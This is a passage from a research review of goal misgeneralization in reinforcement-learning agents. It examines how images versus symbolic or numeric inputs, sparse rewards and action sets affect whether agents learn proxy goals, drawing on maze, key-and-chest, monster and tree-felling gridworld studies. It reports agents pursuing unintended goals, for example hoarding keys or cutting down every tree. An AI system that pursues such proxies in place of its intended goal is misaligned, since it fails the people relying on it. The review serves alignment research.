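Both sets of weights put the chosen flight first, mainly because it is the only one without a stop. They rank flights differently when several are non-stop. For a daytime flight costing 5 and a night flight costing 9, the true weights give scores of −5 and −12, while the learned weights give 5 and 11, so the assistant would book the night flight, which is worse. Shah and colleagues picked these weights by hand as an illustration, so the example shows that underspecification can occur with a very short list of numbers, but not how often a learning algorithm would make this mistake.

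The coordinate gridworld that Langosco and colleagues used to test their definition has a similar limitation, because no agent learned from the coordinates. The researchers generated all the paths with a script on a 20 × 20 grid. They imitated a wrong goal by drawing the shortest path from a random starting cell to the place where the goal used to be. They imitated a capability failure with 50 random moves, except that a path that crossed the original route followed it to the goal.

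These paths can therefore test only the definition. None of the studies above trained a neural network on a plain list of coordinates, the input least like an image, and then tested which goal it pursued.

### How the input affects the proxy and the threshold

Agents can learn wrong goals without seeing pixels. The theorems do not depend on pixels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents competently went to empty corners without pixel observations. The evidence is much weaker on how common this is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce wrong goals, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose environments where agents could easily learn a proxy goal instead.

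The proxy an agent learns seems to depend on its input. An agent that sees a whole maze can learn to go to a particular place in it. The agent in DistShift saw only nine cells and had no coordinates, so it could not identify the top right corner from a distance. It learned to follow the wall, which led to the same place in training.

The share of distinguishing levels needed to keep agents from learning the wrong goal also varies. The table shows the approximate thresholds for ordinary training with PPO.

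| Environment | Input | Proxy | Share that largely prevented the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Image | Right-hand end of the level | 2%, the smallest share tested above zero |
| Cheese in the Corner | Symbol grid | Top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Symbol grid, with the dish on six sheets | Dish | About 1% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Symbol grid, with the dish on one sheet | Dish | Agents were fairly robust even at small shares |

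Agents that saw images in CoinRun needed fewer exceptions than agents that saw symbols in Cheese in the Corner. This is some evidence against the idea that pixels make wrong goals especially hard to prevent. But the two games also differ in their rules, layouts and proxies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the pixels.

The last two rows are a better comparison, because only the encoding differs. In their main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the dish's position on six identical sheets but gave the cheese only one, to encourage agents to pursue the dish. The five extra sheets contained no new information, but they made ordinary training much more likely to produce the wrong goal.

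A simplified network suggests why. Suppose the dish's signal x reaches the network through six inputs with weights w₁ to w₆, so that its total effect is (w₁ + … + w₆)·x. Because the inputs are identical, each weight receives the same update, and the total changes six times as fast as it would with one input. The network can therefore learn to respond to the dish before it learns much about the cheese. Once going to the dish earns nearly all the available reward, there is little left to gain by learning anything else.

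This supports part of the argument that results from visual mazes depend on encoding. Encoding can also change how easily an agent learns a wrong goal when the input is entirely symbolic, so replacing an image with symbols does not remove the effect. The effect also depends on the training method. Regret-based training performed about equally well however many sheets showed the dish.

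## Do state vectors change how well agents generalise and which methods win?

For years, researchers have trained agents on state vectors, which are lists of numbers, to balance poles or move simulated robots. These experiments show whether agents still overfit without images, and whether the methods that work best on state vectors also work best on pixels. They measure reward, so they can't show which goal an agent pursues.

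### Overfitting to a timer

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) first trained agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving to the right, and tested them on 11 new levels. Maps of the pixels that most affected the agents' choices highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. The game is predictable enough that, in a familiar level, the time indicates how far the agent has got. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the target reward of 5,000 in training. Covering the scoreboard during training raised the average test reward from 1,052 to 1,141 with one image network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, where the standard deviation between runs was 40.

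Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting. The agent comes to depend on features of the observation that have no bearing on how the environment works. To study the effect in isolation, they keep the task fixed and change only the observation:

o = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

Here s is the underlying state and θ identifies the level. The function f produces features that mean the same thing in every level, such as the positions of the character and the monsters. g_θ produces features that also depend on the state, but differently in each level, such as a background that scrolls as the character moves. h combines the two, and in these experiments it concatenates them. Within one level, the features from g_θ can be as informative as those from f, so a policy can do just as well in training by relying on them.

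Nothing in this formula requires an image. Song and colleagues ran many of their experiments with f and g_θ producing lists of numbers.

### Why the gap must appear

Song and colleagues began with linear-quadratic control, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, and the cost is quadratic. The policy multiplies the observation by a matrix K to get the action. The best policy across all levels gives the irrelevant features a weight of zero. In a single level, however, infinitely many policies are optimal, because a policy can rely on the irrelevant features to any degree. They prove that when the cost covers only one step and K starts with random weights, gradient descent cannot remove the weight on those features, so a gap between training and test performance must appear.

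A simplified example shows why. Suppose the state is a single number s and the ideal action is also s. One useful input always equals s. Each level also has an irrelevant input of its own, which equals s in that level and zero in every other. With a weight of k₀ on the useful input and kᵢ on the irrelevant input of level i, the action in that level is

a = (k₀ + kᵢ)·s.

All weights start at zero, and gradient descent reduces the squared error over n training levels. Every level pushes k₀ upwards, but only level i affects kᵢ, so k₀ grows n times as fast. Training stops when k₀ + kᵢ = 1, which gives

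k₀ = n/(n + 1) and kᵢ = 1/(n + 1).

The policy is now perfect in every training level. A new level has an irrelevant input whose weight training never changed, so the action is always too small. After training on n levels, it is n/(n + 1) of its correct value, which is 50% for one level, 91% for ten and 99% for 100.

Song and colleagues then measured the generalisation gap in tasks with many steps, using 100 useful features and 1,000 irrelevant ones by default. The gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant features. Adding more linear layers to the policy reduced the gap, even though a stack of linear layers can express only what a single layer can. The improvement must therefore come from inductive bias, meaning that the extra layers change which of the equally good solutions training finds.

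They found similar effects in standard control tasks with neural networks. They turned each state vector into 30 useful and 100 irrelevant numbers, and trained fully connected networks with PPO on ten levels. Training also improved performance on new levels in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, but not in other tasks. Deeper and wider networks often generalised better, but this depended on the task and the type of unit in the network.

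These experiments show that removing the image is not enough to prevent observational overfitting, but not that ordinary state vectors cause much of it. Song and colleagues deliberately added irrelevant numbers, which designers normally leave out. If the state vector for Sonic included the timer, an agent could probably exploit it as the image agents did.

### Too few starting positions

An agent can also overfit to a state vector that contains nothing irrelevant, if it always starts in the same few states. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) gave an early demonstration of this in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*. They varied the number of starting states in training, from 1 to 100 in most tasks, and tested each agent on 100 other starting states. In two of the tasks, they compared training on state vectors with training on pixels.

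| Task | Input | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 numbers | None visible |
| CartPole | Pixels | Clear |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | 6 numbers | Until about 10 starting states |
| Acrobot | Pixels | Until about 10 starting states |
| Reacher (moving an arm to a point) | 11 numbers | Little |
| Thrower (throwing a ball into a box) | 23 numbers | With fewer than 5 starting states |
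| Thrower with five boxes, one of them correct | Numbers, including which box is correct | Even with 100 starting states |

CartPole is the only clear case here in which replacing images with state vectors removed the overfitting. In Acrobot, agents needed about as many starting states with either input, although the image agents trained for ten times as many episodes. Going from one box to five had a larger effect than switching between state vectors and images did in CartPole or Acrobot. With five boxes, the agent has to learn what the number identifying the correct box means, and even 100 examples were not enough.

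Zhang and colleagues also tested whether agents could memorise from state vectors. They divided CartPole's states into three regions and, for each starting state, multiplied the reward in some regions by a random factor between −1 and 1. An agent trained from one starting state learned this false reward, but an agent trained from 100 could not memorise so many false rewards and learned the true one, until the researchers randomised the reward in every region.

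They concluded that agents generalise well in simple simulations once training is varied enough, probably because those simulations contain few misleading patterns. Generalising to natural images was harder. When an agent had to identify a handwritten digit by uncovering it piece by piece, a generalisation gap remained even after training on 10,000 images.

More recent tests on state vectors are less encouraging than the early results from simple simulations. In 2026, Taboga and colleagues trained heating agents that also received only numbers. The agents generalised imperfectly to new houses, where both the physics of the task and the starting state changed.

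Agents can also overfit to an extreme degree when they see grids of symbols. In *Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained agents on two levels of each of three small games, then tested them on three new levels. In one game, WaterPuzzle, the agent must take a key to a door. A PPO agent that saw the whole maze as a grid of symbols won all 20 test games on each of its training levels. It scored zero in every game on the new levels, even though one of them differed from a training level by a single tile. Hu and colleagues think such agents had learned a winning path through a particular map.

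A PPO agent given pixels did better on the new levels when it also received a separate image of the 5 × 5 cells around it. It won seven of 20 games on one new level and collected the key in most games on another. The agent given the same two views as symbols scored nothing on any new level. With only two training levels, these results are weak evidence about typical performance, but they show that a cleaner input does not always improve generalisation. In GoldDigger, another of the games, agents usually scored much higher on new levels with symbols than with pixels.

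### The size of the gap depends on the method

Agents usually learn faster from state vectors than from images, but how much faster depends on the algorithm. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (Yarats, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compares soft actor-critic trained on state vectors and on pixels in six DeepMind Control Suite tasks, each with a maximum score of 1,000. It also lists results for PlaNet, which learns from pixels to predict what will happen next.

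| Task | Soft actor-critic, numbers | Soft actor-critic, pixels | PlaNet, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker: walk | 974 | 33 | 949 |
| Reacher: easy | 953 | 121 | 949 |
| Cheetah: run | 836 | 366 | 701 |
| Ball in cup: catch | 981 | 593 | 861 |
| Finger: spin | 945 | 645 | 659 |
| Cartpole: swing up | 860 | 758 | 802 |

On the walking task, PlaNet learned from pixels and came within 3% of the result from state vectors. Testing only soft actor-critic would have suggested that the task was nearly impossible to learn from pixels in the time available. The problem was therefore mainly how soft actor-critic learned to interpret images. Yarats and colleagues went on to show that training it to reconstruct its images also greatly improved its scores.

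In another experiment by Yarats and colleagues, an agent that learned from images outperformed one that learned from state vectors, reversing the usual result. In normal training, the input affects both what an agent learns from its experience and which experience it collects, because a better policy visits different states. To separate these effects, they trained their improved image agent to the end and saved all its experience as both images and state vectors. They then trained the two new agents on this fixed record, one from each type of input.

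This result shows that part of the usual advantage of state vectors may come from the experience that agents collect with them. But it does not show that pixels are the better input. The record came from an agent that had learned from pixels, and Yarats and colleagues suggest that its behaviour may have differed too much from what an agent with state vectors would have done. The image agent also had the extra task of reconstructing its observations.

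### When the ranking changes

If every method lost the same amount of performance on images, researchers could compare methods on state vectors and expect the same one to win on images. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, tested this with eight methods for training agents without a task reward. An agent first explores for up to 2 million steps, earning a reward that the method itself generates, such as one for reaching states it cannot yet predict. It then has 100,000 steps to learn a task with an ordinary reward. The benchmark has 12 tasks for simulated robots, and each result covers ten random seeds.

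APT and ProtoRL, which reward an agent for varied experience, did best from state vectors, while ICM, which rewards it for its prediction errors, did best from pixels. Most methods scored 20–50% lower from pixels, even though Laskin and colleagues measured each score relative to what long training with a reward achieves on the same kind of input. Exploring first was also more useful with pixels, where an agent that skipped this stage did badly. From state vectors, the same agent was competitive with most of the methods.

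Later work largely overcame the large drop in performance when agents learn from pixels. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports nearly optimal results on the same benchmark with a method that learns a model of the environment. It also warns that the environment hardly changes between exploration and the final task, which makes it easier for such a model to succeed.

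The ranking also changes in Hu and colleagues' results for GoldDigger. The table gives the average score over the three new levels for agents that saw the whole game screen. DQN learns to estimate the value of each action, and this version did not always choose the action with the highest estimate. A2C, like PPO, adjusts the policy directly.

| Algorithm | Pixels | Symbol grid |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 23.8 | 57.7 |
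| DQN | 6.1 | 77.8 |
| A2C | 0.4 | 60.1 |

All three methods did better with symbols, but PPO lost its clear lead. These differences could partly be due to chance in training, because the 20 repetitions behind each figure were test games, apparently played by a single trained agent.

### A reversal on a cube task

*Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) reports the most striking reversal. Its agents learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and must then reach whatever goal state they are given. The paper compares ways of presenting that goal to the policy. The simplest is to supply the goal's state vector or image directly. Another, called VIB, compresses the goal into a short list of partly random numbers, with a penalty for keeping too much information.

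In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, VIB reached 90% of goals from state vectors, compared with 52% for the direct method. From pixels, VIB reached 18% and the direct method 53%. The same algorithm, GCIVL, trained the policy in all four cases.

However, the methods used different networks. With images, the direct method stacked the current picture and the goal picture and processed them together, while VIB and the other methods that encode the goal had to process them separately. When Park and colleagues made the direct method process the pictures separately in two button puzzles, its success rate fell from 22% to zero in one and from 65% to zero in the other.

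Separate processing cannot fully explain the result on the cube task, though. Park and colleagues' own method also processed the images separately, and it reached 89% of goals from state vectors, level with VIB, and 58% from pixels, 40 points ahead of VIB. VIB's results from pixels varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points, but VIB also fell far behind on the other tasks.

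Seven of the tasks exist in both forms, so we can check how unusual the reversal was. The table gives Park and colleagues' results, averaged separately over the five tasks with mazes, cubes and household objects and over the two puzzles. TRA, BYOL-γ and VIP are three other ways of encoding the goal.

| Method | Five tasks, numbers | Five tasks, pixels | Puzzles, numbers | Puzzles, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
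| Dual representation | 64.8 | 42.2 | 14.0 | 0 |
| VIB | 51.6 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Direct | 44.0 | 35.8 | 9.5 | 43.5 |
| BYOL-γ | 30.2 | 17.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| TRA | 27.4 | 22.0 | 7.5 | 0 |
| VIP | 21.2 | 16.4 | 2.0 | 0 |

Outside the puzzles, the methods ranked in the same order, except that VIB dropped from second place to last and BYOL-γ and TRA swapped places. In the puzzles, the direct method did far better from pixels than from state vectors, and every other method failed completely.

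Changing the algorithm while keeping the state vectors changed VIB's results just as much. With the CRL algorithm, VIB reached 7% of goals in the cube task, compared with 20% for the direct method. With GCFBC, VIB reached 10% and the direct method 12%. VIB's lead on state vectors therefore depended on GCIVL as well as on the input. Tomar and colleagues found a similar dependence on the type of task when all their agents learned from images.

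### When the ranking holds

Some improvements do carry over. Schubert, Benjamins and colleagues (2022), in *POLTER*, used the URLB benchmark to test a way of improving exploration without a reward. They save copies of the policy at different points during exploration and add a penalty when the current policy moves too far from the average of those copies:

new loss = old loss + α·D(average policy, current policy),

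where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies and α sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty improved ProtoRL's score by 40% from state vectors, and it also helped RND, which rewards prediction errors. Schubert and colleagues then repeated the test from pixels, with ten random seeds for each of the 12 tasks. ProtoRL and RND gained about as much as they had from state vectors. A third method, CIC, did slightly worse with the penalty from both state vectors and pixels.

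A likely reason for this consistency is that the penalty compares probabilities of actions, and the actions are the same whether the agent sees numbers or images. VIB changes how the agent encodes its goal, so VIB's effect may depend more on the form of the input. This explanation fits both methods, but nobody has tested it on a larger set.

Song and colleagues found that three convolutional networks generalised in the same order on the game CoinRun and on 84 × 84 pictures made from state vectors. These pictures would look meaningless to a person, and half of each one changed from level to level. The better networks' advantage therefore did not depend on recognisable objects. However, all three networks received image-like grids, so the result does not show how they would rank on lists of numbers.

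### What changes when numbers replace pixels

A state vector often contains information that a single image lacks. A photograph of a swinging pole does not show which way it is moving, while CartPole's four numbers include the velocities of the cart and pole. Researchers usually compensate by giving the agent several consecutive images. Yarats and colleagues used three, which amounts to 63,504 numbers for a running robot whose state vector has 17. The network then has to learn to extract the velocities from the images. When they also trained the network to reconstruct its images, a linear formula could recover the robot's positions and velocities from the network's internal encoding. Recovering them was much harder without that extra training.

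Yarats and colleagues tried training the network to produce the state vector directly. This helped less than they had expected, and it made the agent worse at catching a ball in a cup. They suspect that so few numbers provide too little feedback to train a large image network.

The scale of the inputs can also matter. Pixels all have the same range, but a state vector may combine heights, angles and speeds. Suppose a method rewards an agent for reaching states that are far from earlier ones, and two states differ by 1 metre in height and by 20 in speed. The distance between them is √(1² + 20²) ≈ 20.02, almost all of it from speed, so the agent has little reason to explore different heights. If height were measured in centimetres, the height difference would be 100 and would make up most of the distance instead. URLB leaves state vectors as they are unless a method specifies its own encoding,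 so scale could have affected some of its rankings, but Laskin and colleagues did not test this.

Even two state vectors with the same information can differ in how easy they are to learn from. Park and colleagues showed this with a puzzle in which pressing a button switches the colours of that button and its neighbours. They replaced the list of colours with 64 numbers, each giving the fewest presses needed to reach the current arrangement from some other one. Agents learned much faster and solved more puzzles, although each arrangement still had a unique description. The researchers had to calculate the distances in advance, so this was not a fair comparison of methods, but it does show that a result from one state vector may not hold for another.

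The same idea underlies Park and colleagues' dual representation, which describes a goal by its distance from every other state. In a maze, it would describe the cheese by the number of steps to it from each free cell. They prove that the ideal version is the same for any two observations of the same state, so a change of background would not affect it. But an agent has to learn the distances from its observations, and the practical version still failed on the puzzles when the agent was given pixels.

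Some techniques, such as image augmentation, apply only to images. Shifting a picture by a few pixels usually doesn't change its meaning, but adding the same amount to every number in a state vector would produce a different and perhaps impossible state. Laskin and colleagues used an algorithm with image augmentation on pixels and a version without it on state vectors, and Park and colleagues augmented only their images. Their comparisons therefore change the training method as well as the input, and usually the network too.

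Some of these differences would not arise in the small mazes used to study goals. The walls and the cheese do not move, so a single image contains everything the agent needs, and row and column numbers share the same scale. But replacing the image with coordinates would still rule out augmentation, so a method that led because of augmentation would probably lose its lead.

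## Do sparse goal rewards and small action sets limit the results?

The small mazes differ from most tasks in their rewards and actions, as well as in their use of images. The agent usually earns reward by reaching one object, which also ends the episode, and it can do little except move one cell at a time. Either feature could make agents more likely to learn wrong goals than they are in other tasks, or could just make wrong goals easier to notice.

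### What a single reward leaves open

Here is the five-by-five maze again, with two extra pieces of cheese (c):

```
c . . # C
. # . # .
. # c . .
. # # # .
M . . . .
```

Suppose at first that the extra pieces are missing. The mouse (M) earns +1 for reaching the cheese (C) in the top right corner, which ends the episode. A mouse that goes to cheese, a mouse that goes to anything yellow and a mouse that goes to the top right corner all take the shortest route, eight moves along the bottom and up the right-hand side. A fourth mouse sets off upwards and always keeps a wall on its left, so it goes along the top and down through the centre, reaching the cheese after 12 moves. The table shows what each mouse earns if later rewards count in full.

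| The mouse's rule | One cheese | One cheese, −0.1 for every other move | Three cheeses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to cheese | 1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Go to anything yellow | 1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Go to the top right corner | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Keep a wall on the left | 1 | −0.1 | 3 |

The middle column uses the reward from Brown and Young's mazes, which includes a penalty for each move. The wall-follower gets a lower reward because of its detour, but the penalty cannot separate the other three mice, which arrive equally fast. A time penalty rewards speed but gives no information about which object matters.

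In the last column, each of the three cheeses is worth +1 and the episode ends when the mouse has eaten them all. The corner mouse now does badly. The wall-follower's rule is also wrong, but it gets a perfect score because its route happens to be the shortest way to collect all three. The extra rewards still can't distinguish a mouse that seeks cheese from one that seeks yellow things, because every cheese is yellow.

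The rewarded events therefore need to separate the intended goal from a proxy, but they don't need to be frequent. A single reward can do this if the cheese is in a different place in each maze, as the goals were in Brown and Young's training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also use a definition of a distinguishing level that sets no condition on how often the agent is rewarded.

### Wrong goals with frequent rewards

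In three tasks, agents learned wrong goals even though they earned reward many times in an episode, so wrong goals do not require sparse rewards.

In Keys and Chests, which Langosco and colleagues adapted from a Procgen game, the agent earns reward for each chest it opens but none for picking up keys. Opening a chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes reversed that ratio. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version, the training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key could open a chest. The test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so seven keys were useless.

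Langosco and colleagues' agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the top right corner of the screen, which were only a display of its inventory. That mistake depends on the image, but agents also collected too many keys when Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave them symbol grids.

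Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may learn to collect keys because this proxy is less sparse than opening chests. They did not test this idea, and it isn't obviously right. An agent that has mastered the training mazes opens one chest for every key it collects, so the two events are equally common. Collecting keys is more common mainly at the start of training, when the agent may reach chests without having a key. Collecting a key also earns no reward, so the frequency of keys could encourage the agent to collect them only indirectly, for example if the critic learns early that holding a key predicts reward.

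Shah and colleagues studied a task with both rewards and penalties. Their Monster Gridworld is a 14 × 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent earns +1 for an apple and −1 when a monster catches it without a shield. Collecting a shield earns no reward, but if the agent has one when a monster catches it, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The agents received symbol grids and trained with V-MPO rather than PPO.

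Some agents trained on 25-step episodes and others on 100-step or 200-step episodes. In 200-step tests, agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes. Shields are valuable during the first 25 steps because monsters are nearly always present. Later, the agents have often destroyed every monster, and those trained on 25-step episodes had little experience of that situation. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had enough experience of it, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

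A blog post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, lists five goals that an agent might learn here. Collecting only apples or only shields would fail in training. The other three might do about equally well:

- collect both shields and apples;
- collect shields while there are monsters, and collect apples;
- collect exactly five shields, then apples.

The post conjectures that training tends to find the first of these goals, which is the simplest, because more settings of the network's weights would produce it. Shah and colleagues' result fits this only loosely. The agents trained on short episodes were somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when there were monsters, so no single goal on the list describes their behaviour well.

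Shah and colleagues' Tree Gridworld has no episodes at all. The agent earns +1 for each tree it chops down, and it learns continuously in a world that never resets. When n trees are left, out of a maximum of ten, the probability that a new one appears at each step is

max( 10⁻⁶, 0.3 · log(1 + n) / log 11 ).

With eight trees standing, a new one appears about every four steps. With one tree, it takes about 12 steps, and with none, about a million. The best policy is therefore to leave most of the trees standing.

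The agent ran in 256 copies of this world at once. At first it chopped too poorly to endanger the trees, so every improvement in its skill earned more reward. Once it became competent, it cut down every tree in most of the copies, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. It eventually learned to leave trees alone when six or fewer remained. In other runs, where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent never recovered.

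Tree Gridworld is the least convincing of the three as an example of a wrong goal. The agent had little experience of scarcity before it caused one, so it may not have learned that felling the last tree stops new ones from growing. That would be a gap in its knowledge rather than a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues reply that many goals fitted the agent's experience up to that point, from chopping sustainably to chopping as fast as possible. They say its behaviour was closer to the second, but that behaviour also fits an agent that didn't know how trees regrow.

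The other two tasks show that agents can learn wrong goals even when rewards are not sparse. The problem in each was a situation that hardly occurred in training, mazes with spare keys in one and a grid without monsters in the other. But none of these experiments changed only how often the agent received a reward, so sparse rewards might still make wrong goals more common.

The wrong goals also differed in how much they hurt performance. A mouse that runs to an empty corner gets no reward, while an agent that hoards keys mainly loses time. Wrong goals may look more severe when the only reward comes at the end than they would in a task with many small rewards.

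### Where sparse rewards do matter

Sparse rewards strongly affect whether an agent learns anything. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained PPO agents on DoorKey, a gridworld where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents received symbols as input and, without extra help, earned reward only at the end. They succeeded 99.8% of the time on a 5 × 5 grid but only 2.3% on an 8 × 8 grid, where an agent acting almost at random rarely completes the whole sequence to earn the reward.

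Wang and colleagues then had a language model write extra rewards for intermediate steps and revise them after short trial runs. Success on the 8 × 8 grid rose to 97.6%. These agents trained for up to 50% more episodes, but control experiments indicated that extra training alone did not explain the gain. But in LavaGap, where the agent has to get past lava, average success was 64% without the extra rewards and 54% with them, although results varied widely between seeds.

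Researchers who use sparse rewards are therefore largely limited to tasks that an agent can solve by luck early in training. This is a practical reason for using small mazes, so experiments on goals mostly cover tasks with few steps between the start and the reward.

Adding rewards to make a longer task learnable can change what the agent learns to pursue. The usual way to avoid altering the best policy is potential-based shaping, which adds

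γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Φ is a score that the designer gives to each state, and γ is the discount on later rewards. In the maze with one cheese, let Φ be minus the number of steps to the cheese and let γ be 1. The mouse then earns +1 for every move towards the cheese and −1 for every move away from it. The direct route earns 8 in extra rewards. The wall-follower moves away twice and then towards the cheese ten times, so it also earns 8. The corner mouse takes the direct route and does just as well as the cheese mouse. The mouse now gets feedback at every step, but none of it helps to separate the goals.

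Wang and colleagues did not use extra rewards of this form, and they warn that even a single bonus for reaching a milestone can change which paths an agent prefers. Repeated bonuses are riskier. DoorKey has an action for dropping objects, so if every pickup of the key earned a bonus, an agent could drop the key and pick it up again indefinitely. In a maze with only four moves, an agent could collect repeated bonuses by walking in and out of a rewarded cell. A larger set of actions gives an agent more ways to exploit a badly designed reward.

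### What it means to reach an object first

When an agent has only four moves, an experimenter can usually tell where it is going. Brown and Young's preference scores depend on this, because the scores are based on how often the agent reaches each of two objects first.

This count measures a goal well if the agent's behaviour ends at one of a few objects. It would miss a goal such as "stay away from walls" or "collect as much as possible", because neither ends at an object. It also reveals little about an agent that reaches nothing. Such an agent might be unable to find its way, or its goal might be something that the experimenter did not include.

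Even in simple mazes, many tests are uninformative. Mini and colleagues began with 10,000 random mazes for the agent they studied most closely. They discarded mazes where the agent never had to choose between the cheese and the top right corner, or where the cheese was already near that corner, which left 5,239. In some mazes, the agent went to neither place.

The agent's choices were also hard to summarise as a single goal. It was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. For an ideal cheese-seeker, only the number of steps would matter, since it cannot walk through walls. A small action set makes such behaviour easier to see, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent has a single goal.

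Shah and colleagues needed another kind of measure for Tree Gridworld, where the agent never finishes. They put it in a world with a given number of trees that grew back immediately, let it act for 200 steps and compared its reward with those of two reference policies:

affinity = (agent − random) / (greedy − random).

An affinity of 0 means that the agent chops no more trees than it would by acting at random, and 1 means that it chops as many as it can, as the greedy policy does. By the end of training, affinity was close to zero with up to six trees and rose sharply at seven. This measure can detect restraint, which a count of first objects cannot. But the researchers could use it only because they already knew which two kinds of behaviour they wanted to compare.

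### What larger action sets would change

Exploration becomes harder as the number of actions grows. If only four of 15 actions do anything, as in the Procgen maze, an agent acting at random needs 3.75 times as many steps to cover the same ground as it would with only those four. The number of actions grows much faster when buttons can be combined. The research version of the video game Doom has 38 buttons, which allow about 275 billion combinations if each can be up or down. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020) lists how researchers deal with this. One winning entry in a Doom competition reduced the choice to 6 actions, and another reduced it to 256. Small action sets are therefore common even in complex games, and the mazes are less unusual in this respect than they seem.

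A larger action set also gives the agent more ways to earn the same reward. A mouse with four moves has two sensible routes to the cheese in the maze above. In CREATE, a physics puzzle, the agent has to get a ball to a target by placing tools such as ramps, fans and cannons wherever it chooses, and many arrangements could work equally well. More tools need not mean more possible goals, since a ramp and a fan can serve the same one. But an agent can come to pursue a useful means as a goal in itself, as happened with keys and shields, and an agent with more tools has more means that could become goals.

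Actions that change the world also have side effects. A mouse that walks through a maze leaves it almost unchanged, so the experimenter can judge the mouse by where it ends up. But two agents that can cut down trees may earn the same reward and leave very different worlds behind.

All this makes goals harder to infer from behaviour. Langosco and colleagues could calculate whether a path in their coordinate gridworld was goal-directed by using a simple list of possible goals, one for each cell the agent could reach. There is no such obvious list for a robot, whose goal might involve its position, its speed or its energy use. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally hard to say in advance which goals are plausible.

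The action set might also affect which proxy an agent learns. In CoinRun, an agent can "go right" mostly by repeating one action. If it had to turn and then move forward, it would need to keep track of its heading, and following a wall might be easier. The decision tree in DistShift had to move this way, and it learned to follow the wall. However, it also saw only nine cells, so its action set may not have contributed.

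### Experiments that vary the actions

Kanervisto and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to settling this question. In their simplest task, a player and a goal start in random places in a flat area. The player earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Its input is a few numbers that give the direction of the goal and the player's heading, with no image. They changed only the controls and trained ten PPO agents for each version.

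Agents learned fastest when they could move directly in each direction. They learned more slowly with tank-like controls, and slowest when they had to choose an exact angle. With a different software library, however, choosing an angle beat the tank-like controls. Adding unnecessary actions also slowed learning, but much less when the agent could choose several buttons independently than when it had to pick one action from a long list.

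The effects were different in other games. In Doom, allowing the agent to press only one button at a time made even a simple goal-reaching task unreliable, while in the flat area it only slowed learning. More buttons improved results in the harder Doom tasks. In six Atari games, results with the full set of 18 actions and with smaller sets did not clearly differ overall. Agents playing Enduro did better with the full set, although the additional actions did nothing new.

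These results show that the action set can determine whether an agent succeeds, but not whether it changes the agent's goal, because Kanervisto and colleagues measured only scores and speed of learning, and the flat area had just one object to pursue.

In *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, Jain, Szot and Lim (2020) asked whether agents can use actions that were not available in training. They split each set of actions into training, validation and test groups. The sets included 2,111 tools in CREATE, 810 shapes for building towers and 10,000 products to recommend. In a gridworld, each action was a sequence of five moves, so there were 4⁵ = 1,024 actions.

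An agent cannot use an unfamiliar tool sensibly unless it knows what the tool does. Jain and colleagues therefore recorded each tool's effect on a test ball and compressed each tool's recordings into a list of numbers. The policy scores each available tool using its list and the current state, and tends to choose tools with high scores. During training, each episode offered only a random selection of tools.

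This worked fairly well, but the agents' success fell gradually as the new tools became less like the old ones. Agents that could always use every training action did better in training but worse with new actions. They had overfitted to particular actions, much as other agents overfit to particular levels. An agent that started from scratch with the new tools needed about 3 million steps to match the trained agent's immediate performance with them.

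Jain and colleagues also removed the rewards for intermediate steps from CREATE. The agents still generalised well to new tools, but their results varied more. Good generalisation to new actions therefore did not depend on frequent rewards in that environment.

Agents were measured by their success at the task, as in the work by Kanervisto and colleagues, but an agent can succeed while pursuing the wrong goal. In the gridworld, the agent always started in the top left corner and the goal was always in the bottom right. An agent that had learned to go to the bottom right corner would have scored as well with new actions as one that had learned to go to the goal. The tower-building task is similarly ambiguous. Some agents began with a tall but unstable shape, such as a pyramid, and could not build much on top of it. They may have planned badly, or they may have learned to prefer tall pieces.

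*Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations* (2025) continues research on unfamiliar actions, but none of the experiments described above changes the action set while measuring which goal the agent learns. It is therefore unknown whether earlier goals would persist in agents that steer continuously or use tools, as Brown and Young found they did in agents with four moves. Kanervisto and colleagues' flat area would be a convenient place to test this, because reaching one of two objects is the same choice whether the agent uses four buttons or a steering angle.

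## What carries over from one environment to another?

An experimenter can transfer a trained policy to a new environment with little or no further training, or use the same training method to produce a new policy there from scratch. Studies of both kinds of transfer measure reward or success, so they show how well competence carries over, but not whether agents pursue the intended goal in the new environment.

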